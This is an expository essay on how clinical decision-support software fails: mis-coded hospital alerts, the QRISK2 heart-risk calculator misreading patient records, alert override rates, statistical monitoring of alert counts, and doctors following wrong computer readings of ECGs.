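In 1994, OaSiS was about to enter a preliminary evaluation in a cancer clinic. Doctors tried LISA in a few British clinics, and in 2003 its developers planned to include it in a national trial the following year. Twenty years later, Mungle and colleagues still described automated dose advice for this treatment as forthcoming. One of those colleagues, Vaskar Saha, was a leukaemia specialist who had helped develop LISA. The Kolkata centre had built its own system, ADAM, which was undergoing clinical validation in 2024.

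The centre also built software to audit past prescriptions. It plots each child's doses against blood counts and reports how often doctors followed the rules for stopping, reducing and increasing treatment. Hospitals can set the thresholds to match their own protocol. The audit can reveal a pattern of low doses that would be hard to see at a single appointment.

The protocol also needs regular checking. NCCP's *UKALL 14v12 Maintenance Therapy* (2025), from Ireland's national cancer programme, has a version number and a review date one year after publication. Its target ranges are 0.75 to 1.5 for neutrophils and 75 to 150 for platelets, and doctors usually prescribe for four weeks at a time. A program written for weekly changes would need new rules to follow this protocol, even though the drugs are the same.

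Hospitals have meanwhile put many chemotherapy protocols into electronic prescribing systems. Lichtner and colleagues (2020) found that these systems push cancer care towards strict adherence to protocols. They interviewed staff and analysed a hospital's incident reports, in which electronic prescribing appeared both to prevent harm and to contribute to it. Doctors still need a workable way to depart from the standard dose, as the case of the child with the genetic variant shows.

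Newer dose software is also designed to prevent errors in copying data. Taylor, Punt and colleagues (2026), in *A methotrexate dashboard*, connected an existing web tool for high-dose methotrexate to the electronic patient record. The tool uses a mathematical model of how the body clears the drug, and helps doctors decide on supportive care and on glucarpidase, an antidote. Doctors used to enter the data by hand, but the new version retrieves them automatically. Six clinicians helped refine the prototype. Automatic retrieval prevents typing mistakes, but it also removes a chance for a doctor to notice that a result looks wrong.

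Language models have made it much quicker to turn medical guidelines into rules. For *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (2026), two AI coding assistants, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, wrote the code that applies the rules, some of which come from American and Chinese cancer guidelines. The researchers compared the code with the guidelines and reviewed it themselves, but said this was not independent clinical validation. A language model still determines whether the patient meets a clinical condition. If it misreads the record, even a correctly coded rule will give the wrong result.

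VerClin, the system in *Refining and Aligning Clinical Reasoning with Health Guidelines via Formal Constraints* (2026), is closer to the idea behind RED. A language model reads each guideline and writes conditions that make it relevant to a patient and conditions that rule it out. A formal reasoner then combines these conditions and enforces the exclusions, but language models do the later screening by medical specialty and write the final advice. A proof that the reasoner enforces every exclusion would not show that the model had extracted the right exclusions from the guideline, or that the final text respected them.

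## Hospital alerts and a heart-risk calculator that misread patient records

Software can give bad advice even when its rules are right and the patient's record is accurate, because it may not recognise what the record contains. Electronic records store drugs, tests and diagnoses as codes. A rule about a drug matches that drug's code, so it stops working properly if someone changes the code without updating the rule.

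The people who write the rules often don't control the codes the rules rely on. Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, note that the pharmacy often maintains the drug codes and the laboratory the test codes. In one example, a laboratory adopted a newer thyroid function test and changed the code from "TSH" to "TSH3". A rule that reminded doctors to order the test still matched only "TSH", so the reminder appeared for patients who had just had the new test.

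Changing a drug code can stop an alert from appearing. The failure is silent because the screen looks the same as it would for a patient who needs no advice.

### Four malfunctions at a Boston hospital

In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (2016), Wright, Hickman and colleagues investigated four faults at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. The hospital had written its own outpatient record system, so the investigators could read the source code and question the developers.

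One of the faults concerned amiodarone, a drug for irregular heart rhythms that often makes the thyroid gland underactive. The hospital wanted patients on the drug to have a thyroid test every year. Its rule was to suggest ordering a test if the patient had been taking amiodarone for at least a year and had no thyroid test on record from the past year.

In November 2009, the system's internal code for amiodarone changed from 40 to 7099, and nobody updated the rule. Patients already taking the drug kept code 40, so their test reminders continued. But a patient who started amiodarone in January 2010 had code 7099 and would never get a reminder.

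The change had no visible effect for a year, because new patients were not yet due a reminder. After that, the number of reminders gradually fell as patients with the old code stopped taking the drug and others started it under the new code. In February 2013, Wright was demonstrating the alert for another study when it failed to appear for several test patients who had been on amiodarone for over a year and had never had a thyroid test. Staff corrected the rule the next day, and the number of reminders jumped.

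The investigators estimated how many reminders were missing by fitting a linear trend, adjusted for weekends, to the daily counts from before and after the fault. The trend predicted 33,293 reminders during the faulty period, but the system produced 23,519, so about 9,774 were missing. Fewer patients than that were probably affected, because the same reminder can appear several times for one patient.

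The investigators then plotted the history of all 201 active alerts. One of them, which suggested a blood test for lead in two-year-olds, had stopped in 2009 and resumed in 2011. Someone had added conditions to the rule for the child's sex and whether the child smoked, without specifying which answers should count. The system treated these empty conditions as false, so the alert could not appear. That person may have meant to change a different rule.

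The investigators had to restore old backup tapes to establish even this much, because the staff's log of changes had no entry for the edit and an automatic log was faulty. Someone had later removed the two conditions, also without recording it, and this ended the fault more than a year before the investigators discovered it.

The other two malfunctions produced too many alerts. A software upgrade included a small change meant only to make the code easier to maintain, but the change caused reminders to appear for the wrong patients throughout the system. Reminders for mammograms, cervical smears and cholesterol tests appeared in the record of a healthy two-month-old boy.

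The last fault affected an alert that suggested aspirin or a similar drug for patients with coronary artery disease who were not already taking one. The alert relied on a separate service to identify the drugs in this group. After someone restarted that service's server, a database fault made the service report that the group was empty. The alert then appeared for patients with the disease even if they were already taking aspirin.

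| Alert | Cause | Duration | How the fault came to light | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone | New drug code | November 2009 to February 2013 | Failed demonstration | 9,774 alerts missing |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Accidental edit | 850 days | Graph of past alerts | 176,708 alerts missing |
| All reminders | Software upgrade | A few days | Reports from users | 859,182 extra alerts |
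| Aspirin or similar drug | Fault in another system | 19 days | Reports from users | 69,592 extra alerts |

The two silent failures each lasted more than two years. A doctor who sees a mammogram reminder for a baby knows at once that something is wrong. But doctors will notice a missing reminder only if they remember that the test is due, and the hospital installed the reminders because doctors sometimes forget.

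Complaints do not always reach the right people either. Wright and colleagues were surprised to find that users often knew about malfunctions while software developers and patient safety staff mostly did not.

### How widespread the problem is

To find out whether other hospitals had similar problems, Wright and colleagues emailed a survey to a professional association of chief medical information officers, the doctors who oversee a hospital's clinical software. Of the 29 who replied, 27 (93%) had seen at least one malfunction at their organisation, and 19 saw them at least once a year. Eighteen had little or no confidence that their procedures would prevent or detect every malfunction before it reached users, and none was totally confident.

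The survey is too small and unrepresentative to show how common malfunctions are nationally. Officers who had dealt with one probably had more reason to reply, which would make the 93% too high. But nobody could report a silent failure that their hospital had not yet discovered. The survey does show that malfunctions also occurred outside the one hospital with home-made software, since nearly all members of the association seem to have used commercial systems.

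The 2018 study by Wright and colleagues collected 68 malfunctions from 14 American healthcare organisations through interviews, surveys and records of past alerts. The researchers sorted them by cause:

| Cause | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rule built incorrectly | 14 | An age limit of 10 entered instead of 16 |
| Rule designed incorrectly | 11 | A group of drugs left out of the specification |
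| New code without a matching change to the rule | 10 | A new brand of an epilepsy drug |
| Defect in the record software | 10 | An import tool that scrambled diagnosis codes |
| Moving rules between computer systems | 7 | An unfinished rule copied into live use |
| New values or units | 6 | Weight stored in kilograms instead of pounds |
| Other causes | 10 | A flu reminder never switched on because the responsible person was on leave |

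In 37 of the 68 cases, the rule had never worked correctly. The other 31 rules had worked at first and failed later, often because of a change elsewhere. Alerts appeared when they should not have in 33 cases and failed to appear in 18. The true share of missing alerts is probably higher, because users had reported 37 of the malfunctions and are much more likely to notice an unwanted alert than a missing one.

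A rule can also fail because of an automatic update that works as intended. Rules often use a list of codes, called a value set, to represent a group of drugs. Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, describe a value set of drugs that help people stop smoking. An alert suggested treatment if a smoker was not taking any of them. The value set included every product containing varenicline, which was originally sold only as a tablet for smokers.

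In 2021, the American drug regulator approved a varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes. The spray joined the list automatically, so the alert no longer appeared for smokers who used it, even if they were getting no help to stop smoking. One of the researchers saw an advertisement for the spray on Facebook and checked the list. At several other organisations, timolol eye drops for glaucoma had suppressed advice to prescribe a beta-blocker for the heart, because timolol is also a beta-blocker.

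The 2025 study *Applying an Empirical Taxonomy to Alert Malfunctions in a Pragmatic Trial* reports eight malfunctions in a single alert for patients with kidney disease and uncontrolled blood pressure. Most came from errors in designing or building the rule, and the researchers traced the causes mainly through doctors' comments and patients' charts. Finding eight malfunctions in one closely watched alert suggests that hospitals with hundreds of less closely watched alerts may have many undetected malfunctions.

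### A sound risk formula with the wrong diagnoses

QRISK2 is a formula that estimates a person's chance of having a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. British general practitioners (GPs) use it to help decide which patients to offer statins, which lower cholesterol. Many GPs ran it within SystmOne, a patient record system made by the company TPP.

In April 2016, TPP discovered that SystmOne was misreading some of the records it used to fill in the calculator. According to Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016), some clinical codes were missing from the calculator before TPP integrated it into SystmOne. Other errors came from translating between QRISK2's coding scheme, Read 2, and SystmOne's, CTV3. TPP estimated that the errors affected 260,000 to 270,000 patients, or about 100 in each of 2,600 practices.

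In a letter from NHS England to these practices, *In full*, Geddes explained that scores calculated since 2009 might be wrong if SystmOne had filled in the form from the patient's record. The problem did not affect QRISK2's online version or scores for which a doctor had cleared the form and typed in the information.

An invented example shows how losing one diagnosis can change a patient's treatment. In a common type of risk formula, a diagnosis multiplies the rate of heart attacks and strokes by a fixed factor. If *r* is the ten-year risk without the diagnosis and *h* is the factor, the risk with the diagnosis is:

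correct risk = 1 − (1 − *r*)^*h*

Suppose a patient has rheumatoid arthritis, which raises the risk of heart disease, but the calculator does not recognise the code for it. The displayed risk is 7.9%. If the factor for rheumatoid arthritis is 1.4, the correct risk is 1 − 0.921^1.4, or 10.9%. The difference matters because NICE, which issues treatment guidance in England, recommends offering statins when the risk is above 10% if lifestyle changes are ineffective or unsuitable. Before 2014, the threshold was 20%. The next table shows the same error for this patient (B) and two others.

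| Patient | Displayed risk | Correct risk | Consequence of the lost diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0% | 4.2% | None, because both scores are below the thresholds |
| B | 7.9% | 10.9% | No statin offer after the threshold fell in 2014 |
| C | 15.5% | 21.0% | No statin offer before 2014 |

At the time, 20% was also the threshold for offering blood pressure drugs to people with mildly raised blood pressure, so patient C might have missed those as well. Other errors, such as misreading a former smoker as a current smoker, would overestimate the risk and could lead people to take drugs they did not need.

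TPP asked GPs to stop using the calculator while it investigated. With help from national bodies, it produced new code mappings and validated the calculator. On 9 June, the MHRA (2016), which regulates medicines and medical devices in Britain, confirmed that TPP had fixed the problem. It told patients to keep taking their prescribed medicines.

Practices then had to review the affected patients. TPP provided reports that compared each patient's original score with a new one, and NHS England's clinical directors recommended dealing with them in this order:

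1. Patients not on statins whose score had risen from below 20% to 20% or more, and some others who needed statins because of a high-risk condition.
2. Patients not on statins whose score had risen from below 10% to between 10% and 20%.
3. Patients on statins whose score had fallen from 10% or more to below 10%.
4. Patients with high blood pressure, not on drugs for it, whose score had risen from below 20% to 20% or more.

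New scores were hard to interpret for patients in the third group, because statins lower cholesterol, which lowers the score. A new score of 8% might mean that the patient had never needed the drug or that it was working. The clinical directors advised GPs to tell these patients that nobody knew what their correct score would have been without treatment. Patients could then continue taking statins, or try stopping and have their risk recalculated each year.

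The new scores were also a poor measure of the original error, because TPP calculated them from each patient's latest data. If a man scored 8% in 2010 and 12% in 2016, the increase might be due to a missing code or to his being six years older. To separate the two, someone would have to recalculate the 2010 score from the information available in 2010.

The four groups were meant to identify people whose treatment might need to change, so they could leave out people who had already been harmed. For example, a woman might have wrongly scored 8% in 2014, received no statin and had a heart attack in 2015. By 2016, she would probably be taking a statin and blood pressure drugs, so she would not be in any of the groups. Anyone who had died would also be missing. Finding these people would require searching for heart attacks and strokes among everyone who had received a low score, then recalculating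 each score from the data at the time.

The MHRA said the overall risk to affected patients was low but did not estimate how many had missed treatment or suffered harm. According to Digital Health, TPP said most changes in the score were too small to affect treatment and GPs would need to see only a "handful" of patients again.

Even a few misclassified patients per practice could add up across so many practices. As an invented example, suppose two patients per practice, or 5,200 in total, had scores on the wrong side of a threshold. If half of them (2,600 patients) missed a statin that would have reduced their ten-year risk from 12% to 9%, an error left uncorrected for ten years would lead to 78 additional heart attacks and strokes (2,600 × 0.03). The increase would be hard to notice in any single practice.

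### What overrides reveal

Doctors can dismiss alerts, and they nearly always dismiss some kinds. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a 2025 review, cites override rates of 49% to 96% for warnings about drug interactions, with a median of 87%.

Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, found similarly high override rates for other alerts at the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group. They examined about 1,500 alerts that interrupt hospital staff. Eleven of these accounted for nearly half of all overrides, and staff dismissed them about 95% of the time, compared with an average of 75% for the others.

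More specific alerts can do better. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) covers a warning that appears only for patients whose genes affect how quickly their bodies break down certain painkillers. Clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts, or 37%. The rate was 4% in emergency medicine but 57% in rheumatology. It was 60% for patients who had taken such painkillers before, perhaps because clinicians believed these patients tolerated them.

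These rates do not measure how often the clinicians were right. In the Boston studies described earlier, reviewers approved of most overrides of drug-interaction alerts but not most overrides of kidney warnings. A doctor may also override an alert and still act on the risk.

*QT prolongation alerts lead to monitoring but rarely to therapeutic changes* (Simona, Lourenço and colleagues, 2026) describes 154 hospital patients in Geneva whose doctors had overridden warnings that a combination of drugs could cause a dangerous heart rhythm. Within a week, 138 of the patients (90%) had an electrocardiogram, which can reveal the problem, but doctors changed the drugs of only three. Only five of the electrocardiogram requests gave this risk as the reason, so many of the tests might have taken place without the alert.

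Many of these alerts were also of doubtful value, because the program counted drugs that patients were to take only if needed, even if they had not taken any recently. If it had ignored those drugs, 72 of the 154 alerts would not have appeared. Some doctors may therefore have had good reason to continue with the prescription.

Acceptance can be equally misleading. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) reports that doctors overrode more than half of the alerts about blood pressure treatment in patients with kidney disease, often saying they would repeat the measurement or discuss it with the patient. When doctors used the alert to place an order, they signed the order only about a third of the time.

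If doctors already dismiss most instances of an alert, a fault in the rule that triggers it may not change its override rate much. Suppose an alert appears 1,000 times a month and doctors override it 900 times. If a coding error then triggers it for another 200 patients who don't need it, and doctors override all 200, the override rate rises from 90% to 92%. Staff might attribute that rise to alert fatigue, the tendency to stop paying attention after too many unhelpful warnings. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) warns that dismissing alerts can become a habit, so doctors may also miss the correct ones.

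A silent failure may not affect the override rate. If a new drug code makes half of the original 1,000 alerts disappear, and doctors override 450 of the remaining 500, the rate is still 90%. The hospital has no overrides to study for the patients whose alerts disappeared, because their doctors never saw them.

The comments that doctors enter when dismissing an alert are often more useful. One alert recommended monitoring blood levels of cyclosporine, which is necessary when the drug protects a transplanted organ but not when it treats dry eyes. Wright and colleagues report that a user overrode it with the comment "cyclosporine is eye drops!", which led staff to the fault. In another case, doctors kept writing that patients had already received the insulin an alert was suggesting. The rule had missed some earlier doses.

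At the Mayo Clinic, Al Wahsh and colleagues showed the most overridden alerts to a panel of more than 30 clinical and technical staff. One alert prompted staff to verify the medicines a patient was taking before admission, and they took no action 99% of the time. The panel explained that this alert appeared when doctors opened the medication list before pharmacists had finished their part.

Another alert, about isolating infectious patients, began firing much more often in April 2023, around the time the hospital ended universal masking. Technical staff found no error in its logic, but nurses said in interviews that they considered the task outside their role. Al Wahsh and colleagues recommended sending the alert only to infection-control staff.

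This approach is good at finding alerts that waste people's time. But it starts with the alerts staff override most often, so it is unlikely to find an alert that has stopped appearing.

### Tests, reference calculators and counts of alerts

A regression test checks whether software that used to work still does. Hospital staff keep a set of sample patients for whom they know the correct advice, and run them through the system after every change. The table gives a rough assessment of what these tests and routine monitoring of alert counts would have found.

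| Fault | Regression tests | Monitoring of alert counts |
|---|---|---|
| New code for amiodarone | Only with a newly created test patient | Slowly, if at all |
| Accidental edit to the lead rule | Yes, if staff retested every rule | Yes, when the alerts stopped |
| Upgrade that affected all reminders | Yes, before release | Yes, but only after users saw the alerts |
| Failure of the drug classification service | Only if tests continued after the restart | Yes, but only after users saw the alerts |
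| Wrong codes in QRISK2 | Only if the correct scores were known | Probably not |

An existing test patient on amiodarone would have had the old code, 40, so the test would have kept passing. To catch the fault, testers would have needed to prescribe the drug to a new patient through the ordinary screen, which would have assigned code 7099, and enter a start date more than a year earlier.

Wright and colleagues recommend testing rules in the live system, because differences between test and live systems can cause faults. They also want software that shows which rules use a code before anyone changes that code. Such software would have addressed the cause of the amiodarone fault if someone had then updated the rule.

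Testers can check a risk score against a reference calculator. To test SystmOne, they could create records with various coded diagnoses and let the software fill in the QRISK2 form. They would then read the same records themselves, type the details into the online calculator and compare the scores. If they typed the details into both calculators, the scores would agree and they would miss the fault, because it lay in how SystmOne filled in the form from the records.

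Testers also need records that cover every relevant code. If SystmOne recognised nine of ten codes for a disease, a test using one of those nine would not find the missing code. And if both calculators used the same faulty list of codes, they would agree on the wrong score, so testers also need to compare the results with their own reading of the record.

Monitoring how often an alert appears requires less knowledge of the rule. Suppose an alert normally appears 200 times each weekday, with a standard deviation of 20. A common method is to warn staff when the count is more than three standard deviations from the average, here below 140 or above 260. If an edit stops the alert, the count falls to zero and staff receive a warning the same day.

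In one case that Wright and colleagues collected, a hospital stopped receiving results from an outside service that checked whether medical scans were appropriate. The service normally triggered more than 1,000 alerts a day. The failure lasted four days, and no user complained, but automatic monitoring detected that the number of alerts had fallen to zero.

A gradual decline is harder to detect. Suppose alerts average 200 a day for a year after a code change, then the daily average falls by two each month as new patients replace old ones. Staff could use monthly averages, which vary less than daily counts. If a month has 20 weekdays and the days are independent, the standard deviation of the monthly average is 20 ÷ √20, or about 4.5. The lower limit is then 200 − (3 × 4.5), or about 187. The expected average falls below this in the seventh month of the decline, 19 months after the code change.

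That would be much sooner than the 39 months it took to discover the amiodarone fault, but it assumes that 200 remains the right number for comparison. Hospitals grow and change, so staff might instead compare each month with the average of the previous three. During the decline, that average would fall along with the alerts, so the latest month would be only about four alerts below it, well within the limit, and the monitoring would miss the fault.

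A rule that was wrong from the start also has no earlier correct counts for comparison. More than half of the 68 malfunctions in the 2018 study were of this kind, so monitoring cannot replace testing before release.

Monitoring also produces false alarms. If counts follow a normal distribution, about 0.27% fall outside the three-standard-deviation limits by chance. Daily checks of 201 alerts would produce about one false warning every two days, and checks of 1,500 alerts would produce about four a day. Most warnings may be false, as with medical alarms for rare conditions.

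More sophisticated statistics may help. *Using statistical anomaly detection models to find clinical decision support malfunctions* (Ray, McEvoy and colleagues, 2018) evaluated six models. *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record* (2017) reports that statistical limits, when applicable, worked reasonably well on past data. Having experts review graphs was a robust alternative but took a lot of staff time.

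Counting the inputs to a rule can reveal a coding problem earlier than counting its alerts. In the 2018 study, an analyst noticed that prescriptions for one brand of the epilepsy drug carbamazepine had suddenly fallen. Doctors had switched to a new brand, Equetro, which was missing from a rule about blood tests. New amiodarone prescriptions under code 40 would have fallen to zero as soon as the code changed, about a year before the first reminder went missing.

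## Doctors who follow a wrong computer reading of an electrocardiogram

An electrocardiogram (ECG) traces the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin, and many machines print a suggested diagnosis above the trace. Doctors can check this diagnosis against the trace, whereas a missing alert gives them nothing to check. GE Healthcare's *Marquette 12SL ECG Analysis Program Physician's Guide* (2019), which documents a program sold since 1980, warns that a qualified physician must review every analysis. This review protects patients only if doctors notice when the printed diagnosis is wrong.

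### From electrical signal to printed diagnosis

In a normal heartbeat, the trace shows a small P wave as the upper chambers of the heart (the atria) contract. A tall, sharp QRS complex follows as the lower chambers contract, and then a T wave as they recover. GE's program takes ten seconds of signal from 12 leads, which are views of the heart from different angles, and works through these steps:

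1. It filters out signals that the heart cannot produce, such as the hum of mains electricity and the slow drift caused by breathing.
2. It adds up the filtered signal from all 12 leads and counts a beat when the total crosses a threshold. It then raises the threshold for 200 milliseconds (ms) to avoid counting the T wave as another beat.
3. It groups the beats by shape, lines up those of the main type and takes the middle voltage at each instant. If five beats give 0, 5, 10, 15 and 100, the middle value is 10 and the average is 26, so interference in one beat does little damage.
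4. It marks where each wave in this typical beat starts and ends, measures the waves, and searches the whole recording again for P waves.
5. It applies diagnostic rules in a fixed order, starting with the heart's rhythm.

A mistake in finding the beats spoils all the later steps, even if every diagnostic rule is medically correct.

One of the rules concerns atrial fibrillation, in which the atria quiver instead of contracting together. The P waves disappear and the heartbeat becomes irregular. Clots can form in the atria and cause a stroke, so doctors often prescribe anticoagulants, which prevent clots but can cause serious bleeding. If no other named rhythm fits an adult's trace, the program prints "Atrial fibrillation" when either of these conditions holds:

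- The longest interval between beats exceeds the shortest by more than 15% of the average interval, the intervals follow no organised pattern, and the program finds no regular atrial rhythm.
- The atrial rate is above 400 per minute.

Suppose a patient without atrial fibrillation has an average interval of 800 ms, but two beats come early. The shortest interval is 560 ms and the longest, during the pause after an early beat, is 1,040 ms. The difference is 480 ms, or 60% of the average, far above the 15% limit. If the early beats follow no pattern, the program can avoid a false diagnosis only by finding the P waves. These are small, and electrical signals from a shivering patient's muscles can hide them. If the program finds no regular atrial rhythm, it prints "Atrial fibrillation".

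A doctor may be able to see the P waves that the program missed. The program always analyses the detailed signal, while staff can choose a smoother version for the printout, so the doctor may see less noise. A misplaced electrode, however, changes the trace for both the doctor and the program, and GE Healthcare says that physicians and computers both often make mistakes when a recording is noisy.

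### Experiments with wrong readings

Researchers have done several experiments showing what people do when a computer gives wrong advice about ECGs, but there were none for reactor diagnosis or the leukaemia program LISA. Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti (2003), in *Computer decision support as a source of interpretation error*, tested 30 residents (doctors in specialist training) in internal medicine. Each resident read some traces with the computer's interpretation and others without it. Cardiologists had already decided the correct findings.

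| Computer's interpretation | Findings read correctly without seeing it | Findings read correctly after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 53.1% | 68.1% |
| Incorrect | 56.7% | 48.3% |

Overall, the residents were more accurate with the computer's help. The fall from 56.7% to 48.3% could have been chance, but the evidence that wrong interpretations influenced them is much clearer. Residents who saw an incorrect interpretation agreed with it 67.7% of the time. Those who had not seen it reached the same wrong conclusion 34.6% of the time, presumably because some traces mislead both people and computers.

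A wrong computer reading can also change the treatment doctors recommend without changing how they read the trace. Southern and Arnsten (2009), in *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*, gave 105 residents an ECG and a short account of the patient. Some printouts had no computer interpretation, while others wrongly suggested that part of the heart was losing its blood supply. According to *Article review* (2010), a post on a medical blog, 30% of the residents with the wrong interpretation recommended an urgent procedure to restore blood flow, compared with 10% of the others. The two groups' readings of the trace did not differ, so an experiment that recorded only those readings would have missed the computer's influence.

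### Treatment for a rhythm that patients did not have

These experiments used case descriptions, so no patient received the wrong treatment. Bogun, Anh and colleagues (2004) studied real patients in *Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences*. They reread 2,298 ECGs from 1,085 patients that a computer had labelled as atrial fibrillation. The label was wrong on 442 ECGs (19%) from 382 patients (35%).

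The ordering physicians failed to correct the wrong label for 92 of these 382 patients. Of the 382, 39 then received inappropriate treatment, including anticoagulants and drugs for irregular heart rhythms, and 90 had unnecessary tests. The wrong label led to a final diagnosis of intermittent atrial fibrillation in 43 patients. That diagnosis is difficult to disprove later because doctors expect a normal ECG between episodes.

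A 2019 study from Swedish primary care, *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, allows a rough comparison. It also counted atrial flutter, a related rhythm that the computer got wrong more often than fibrillation.

| Result | Bogun and colleagues | Swedish primary care |
|---|---|---|
| Patients labelled by the computer | 1,085 | 988 |
| Patients wrongly labelled | 382 (35%) | 89 (9%) |
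| Wrong labels that doctors left uncorrected | 92 (24% of wrong labels) | 36 (40% of wrong labels) |
| Uncorrected labels as a share of all patients labelled | 8.5% | 3.6% |
| Patients given inappropriate drugs | 39 | 12 (anticoagulants) |

The Swedish computer mislabelled its patients only about a quarter as often. The share of patients left with a wrong label was also lower, but by less, because the Swedish doctors failed to correct a larger proportion of the mistakes. We would expect this pattern if doctors check a more accurate computer less carefully, a risk that the cardiology editorial *Will You Tell Them When They Are Wrong?* (2025) also raises. The comparison cannot establish the cause, since the patients, doctors and software all differed, and 89 mistakes is a small number.

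### Current rule-based and learned readers

Manufacturers have revised their programs many times since the experiment by Tsai and colleagues and the patient study by Bogun and colleagues, but errors are still common. *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation* (2025) found that about 39% of the automatic readings for 526 patients were wrong. The errors included false diagnoses and missed ones.

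Physicians in another 2025 study, *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations*, changed about 30% of 159,630 automated readings before finalising them. They changed readings from older versions of GE's program more often. The newer versions may make fewer mistakes, or physicians may trust them more. The number of changes alone cannot distinguish between these explanations, because it does not show which changes were right or how many wrong readings the physicians accepted.

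Other ECG-reading programs use learned models. GE added a neural network in 2011 to recognise heart attacks and related conditions, so one product can contain both a learned model and written rules. *Diagnostic accuracy of the PMcardio smartphone application* (2023) evaluates an AI program that reads ECGs on doctors' phones. Its developers had previously reported testing its algorithms on more than 12,000 cases. The study describes false alarms as a continuing concern with computerised ECG readings in general.

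One of the clearest experiments on how doctors respond to an AI's mistakes used mammograms instead of ECGs. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes how Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the proportion of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The product was fictional, so these percentages may not apply to software in daily use.

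Some authors have suggested that physicians save time by reading only the ECGs that the computer calls abnormal. The PMcardio study reports evidence from several settings that a computer's "normal" is reliable. *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation* warns that skipping the ECGs the computer calls normal increases the risk of a wrong reading, because nobody would catch an abnormality that the computer missed. Even a correct "normal" does not rule out a heart attack. In a study cited by GE Healthcare, the first ECG in the emergency department was normal in 30,759 of 391,208 heart attack patients, or about 8%.

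### When the doctor and the computer make the same mistake

A safety case might claim that a doctor's review will stop most wrong readings. As in the earlier formula for harm from wrong advice, whether this is true depends on how often the doctor is also wrong when the computer is wrong.

Suppose the computer and the doctor each misread 10% of ECGs. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of cases. If the doctor instead accepts half of the computer's wrong readings, both are wrong in 0.1 × 0.5, or 5%, of cases. The table shows both results for 10,000 ECGs, with the doctor making 1,000 errors in total either way.

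| Doctor's behaviour | Both wrong | Only the computer wrong | Only the doctor wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors independent | 100 | 900 | 900 |
| Accepts half of the wrong readings | 500 | 500 | 500 |

An audit of the doctor's average accuracy would give 90% in both rows, so it would not show that five times as many computer errors were getting past the review. Counting disagreements could even mislead a hospital, which might take the fall from 1,800 to 1,000 as a sign that the computer and its doctors were doing well.

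The difference matters most if a specialist settles every disagreement. If the specialist is always right, a patient receives a wrong reading only when the doctor and computer agree on a wrong one. That would happen to at most 100 patients in the first row but as many as 500 in the second.

The results of Tsai and colleagues suggest that a shared error rate of 1% is too optimistic, even for doctors who never see the computer's answer. When the computer was wrong, residents who had not seen its answer reached the same wrong conclusion in 34.6% of cases. If the computer is wrong 10% of the time, this gives a shared error rate of about 3.5%. The rate rises to about 6.8% if doctors see the computer's answer and agree with it in 67.7% of the cases where it is wrong. These figures only illustrate the scale, because the experiment used selected traces and doctors who were still in training.

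### Ways to make the check more independent

Doctors could write down their own reading before the computer displays its answer. Judging by the figures from Tsai and colleagues, this might remove up to half of the shared errors, but not those caused by a misleading trace. It would work less well if doctors changed their minds after seeing the computer's answer. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites a study in which clinicians abandoned their own correct decision for a computer's wrong advice in 6% of cases. Keeping the first reading on record would at least let a specialist see the disagreement.

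Doctors who read the electrocardiogram before seeing the computer's reading lose much of the time the software saves, as engineers do when they make a separate list of wiring failures. A study cited by GE Healthcare found that the software saved experienced readers 24 to 28% of their time. A hospital might require doctors to read first only for diagnoses that lead to risky treatment, such as a first diagnosis of atrial fibrillation. The software would then have to hide its answer until the doctor had finished, and ask for the doctor's reading in a way that didn't reveal it had found something.

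The computer could also show how uncertain it is. GE's program already puts "possible" or "cannot rule out" before some diagnoses, depending on the shape of the waves, but these phrases are not measured probabilities. The best evidence is on another way to show uncertainty, offering several diagnoses. Novotny, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals*, asked 15 cardiology trainees and 15 from other specialties to read 100 ECGs with no suggestion, one suggestion or four.

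A single suggestion improved accuracy when correct and reduced it when wrong. In a later analysis of the same readings, a wrong suggestion reduced accuracy by 43% among the cardiology trainees and by 59% among the others. Offering four suggestions improved accuracy, but one of the four was always correct. A real program sometimes leaves the right diagnosis off its list, and the experiment does not show whether doctors would then consider diagnoses that were not listed. The trainees' confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right, so doctors who checked only the readings they felt unsure about would miss many errors.

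Showing the measurements would help a doctor see where the program went wrong. For the shivering patient, the printout could mark the two early beats and state that the program found no regular atrial rhythm. The doctor would then know to look for P waves. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* suggests making users aware of a system's reasoning as one possible remedy for automation bias, but this suggestion isn't evidence that the remedy works. A convincing explanation might even make a doctor more likely to accept a wrong answer. A machine-learned program may also have no comparable measurements to show.

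Training has to avoid teaching doctors to distrust every computer reading. In interviews for *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation* (2025), clinicians said their teachers had told them to ignore the printed interpretation. Ignoring it would make their readings more independent, but they would lose the computer's help. GE Healthcare's *When—and where—can ECG algorithms help humans?* reports a study by Kashou in which computer interpretation improved the accuracy of non-cardiologists by up to 19.9%. GE sells such software, but Tsai and colleagues also found a benefit.

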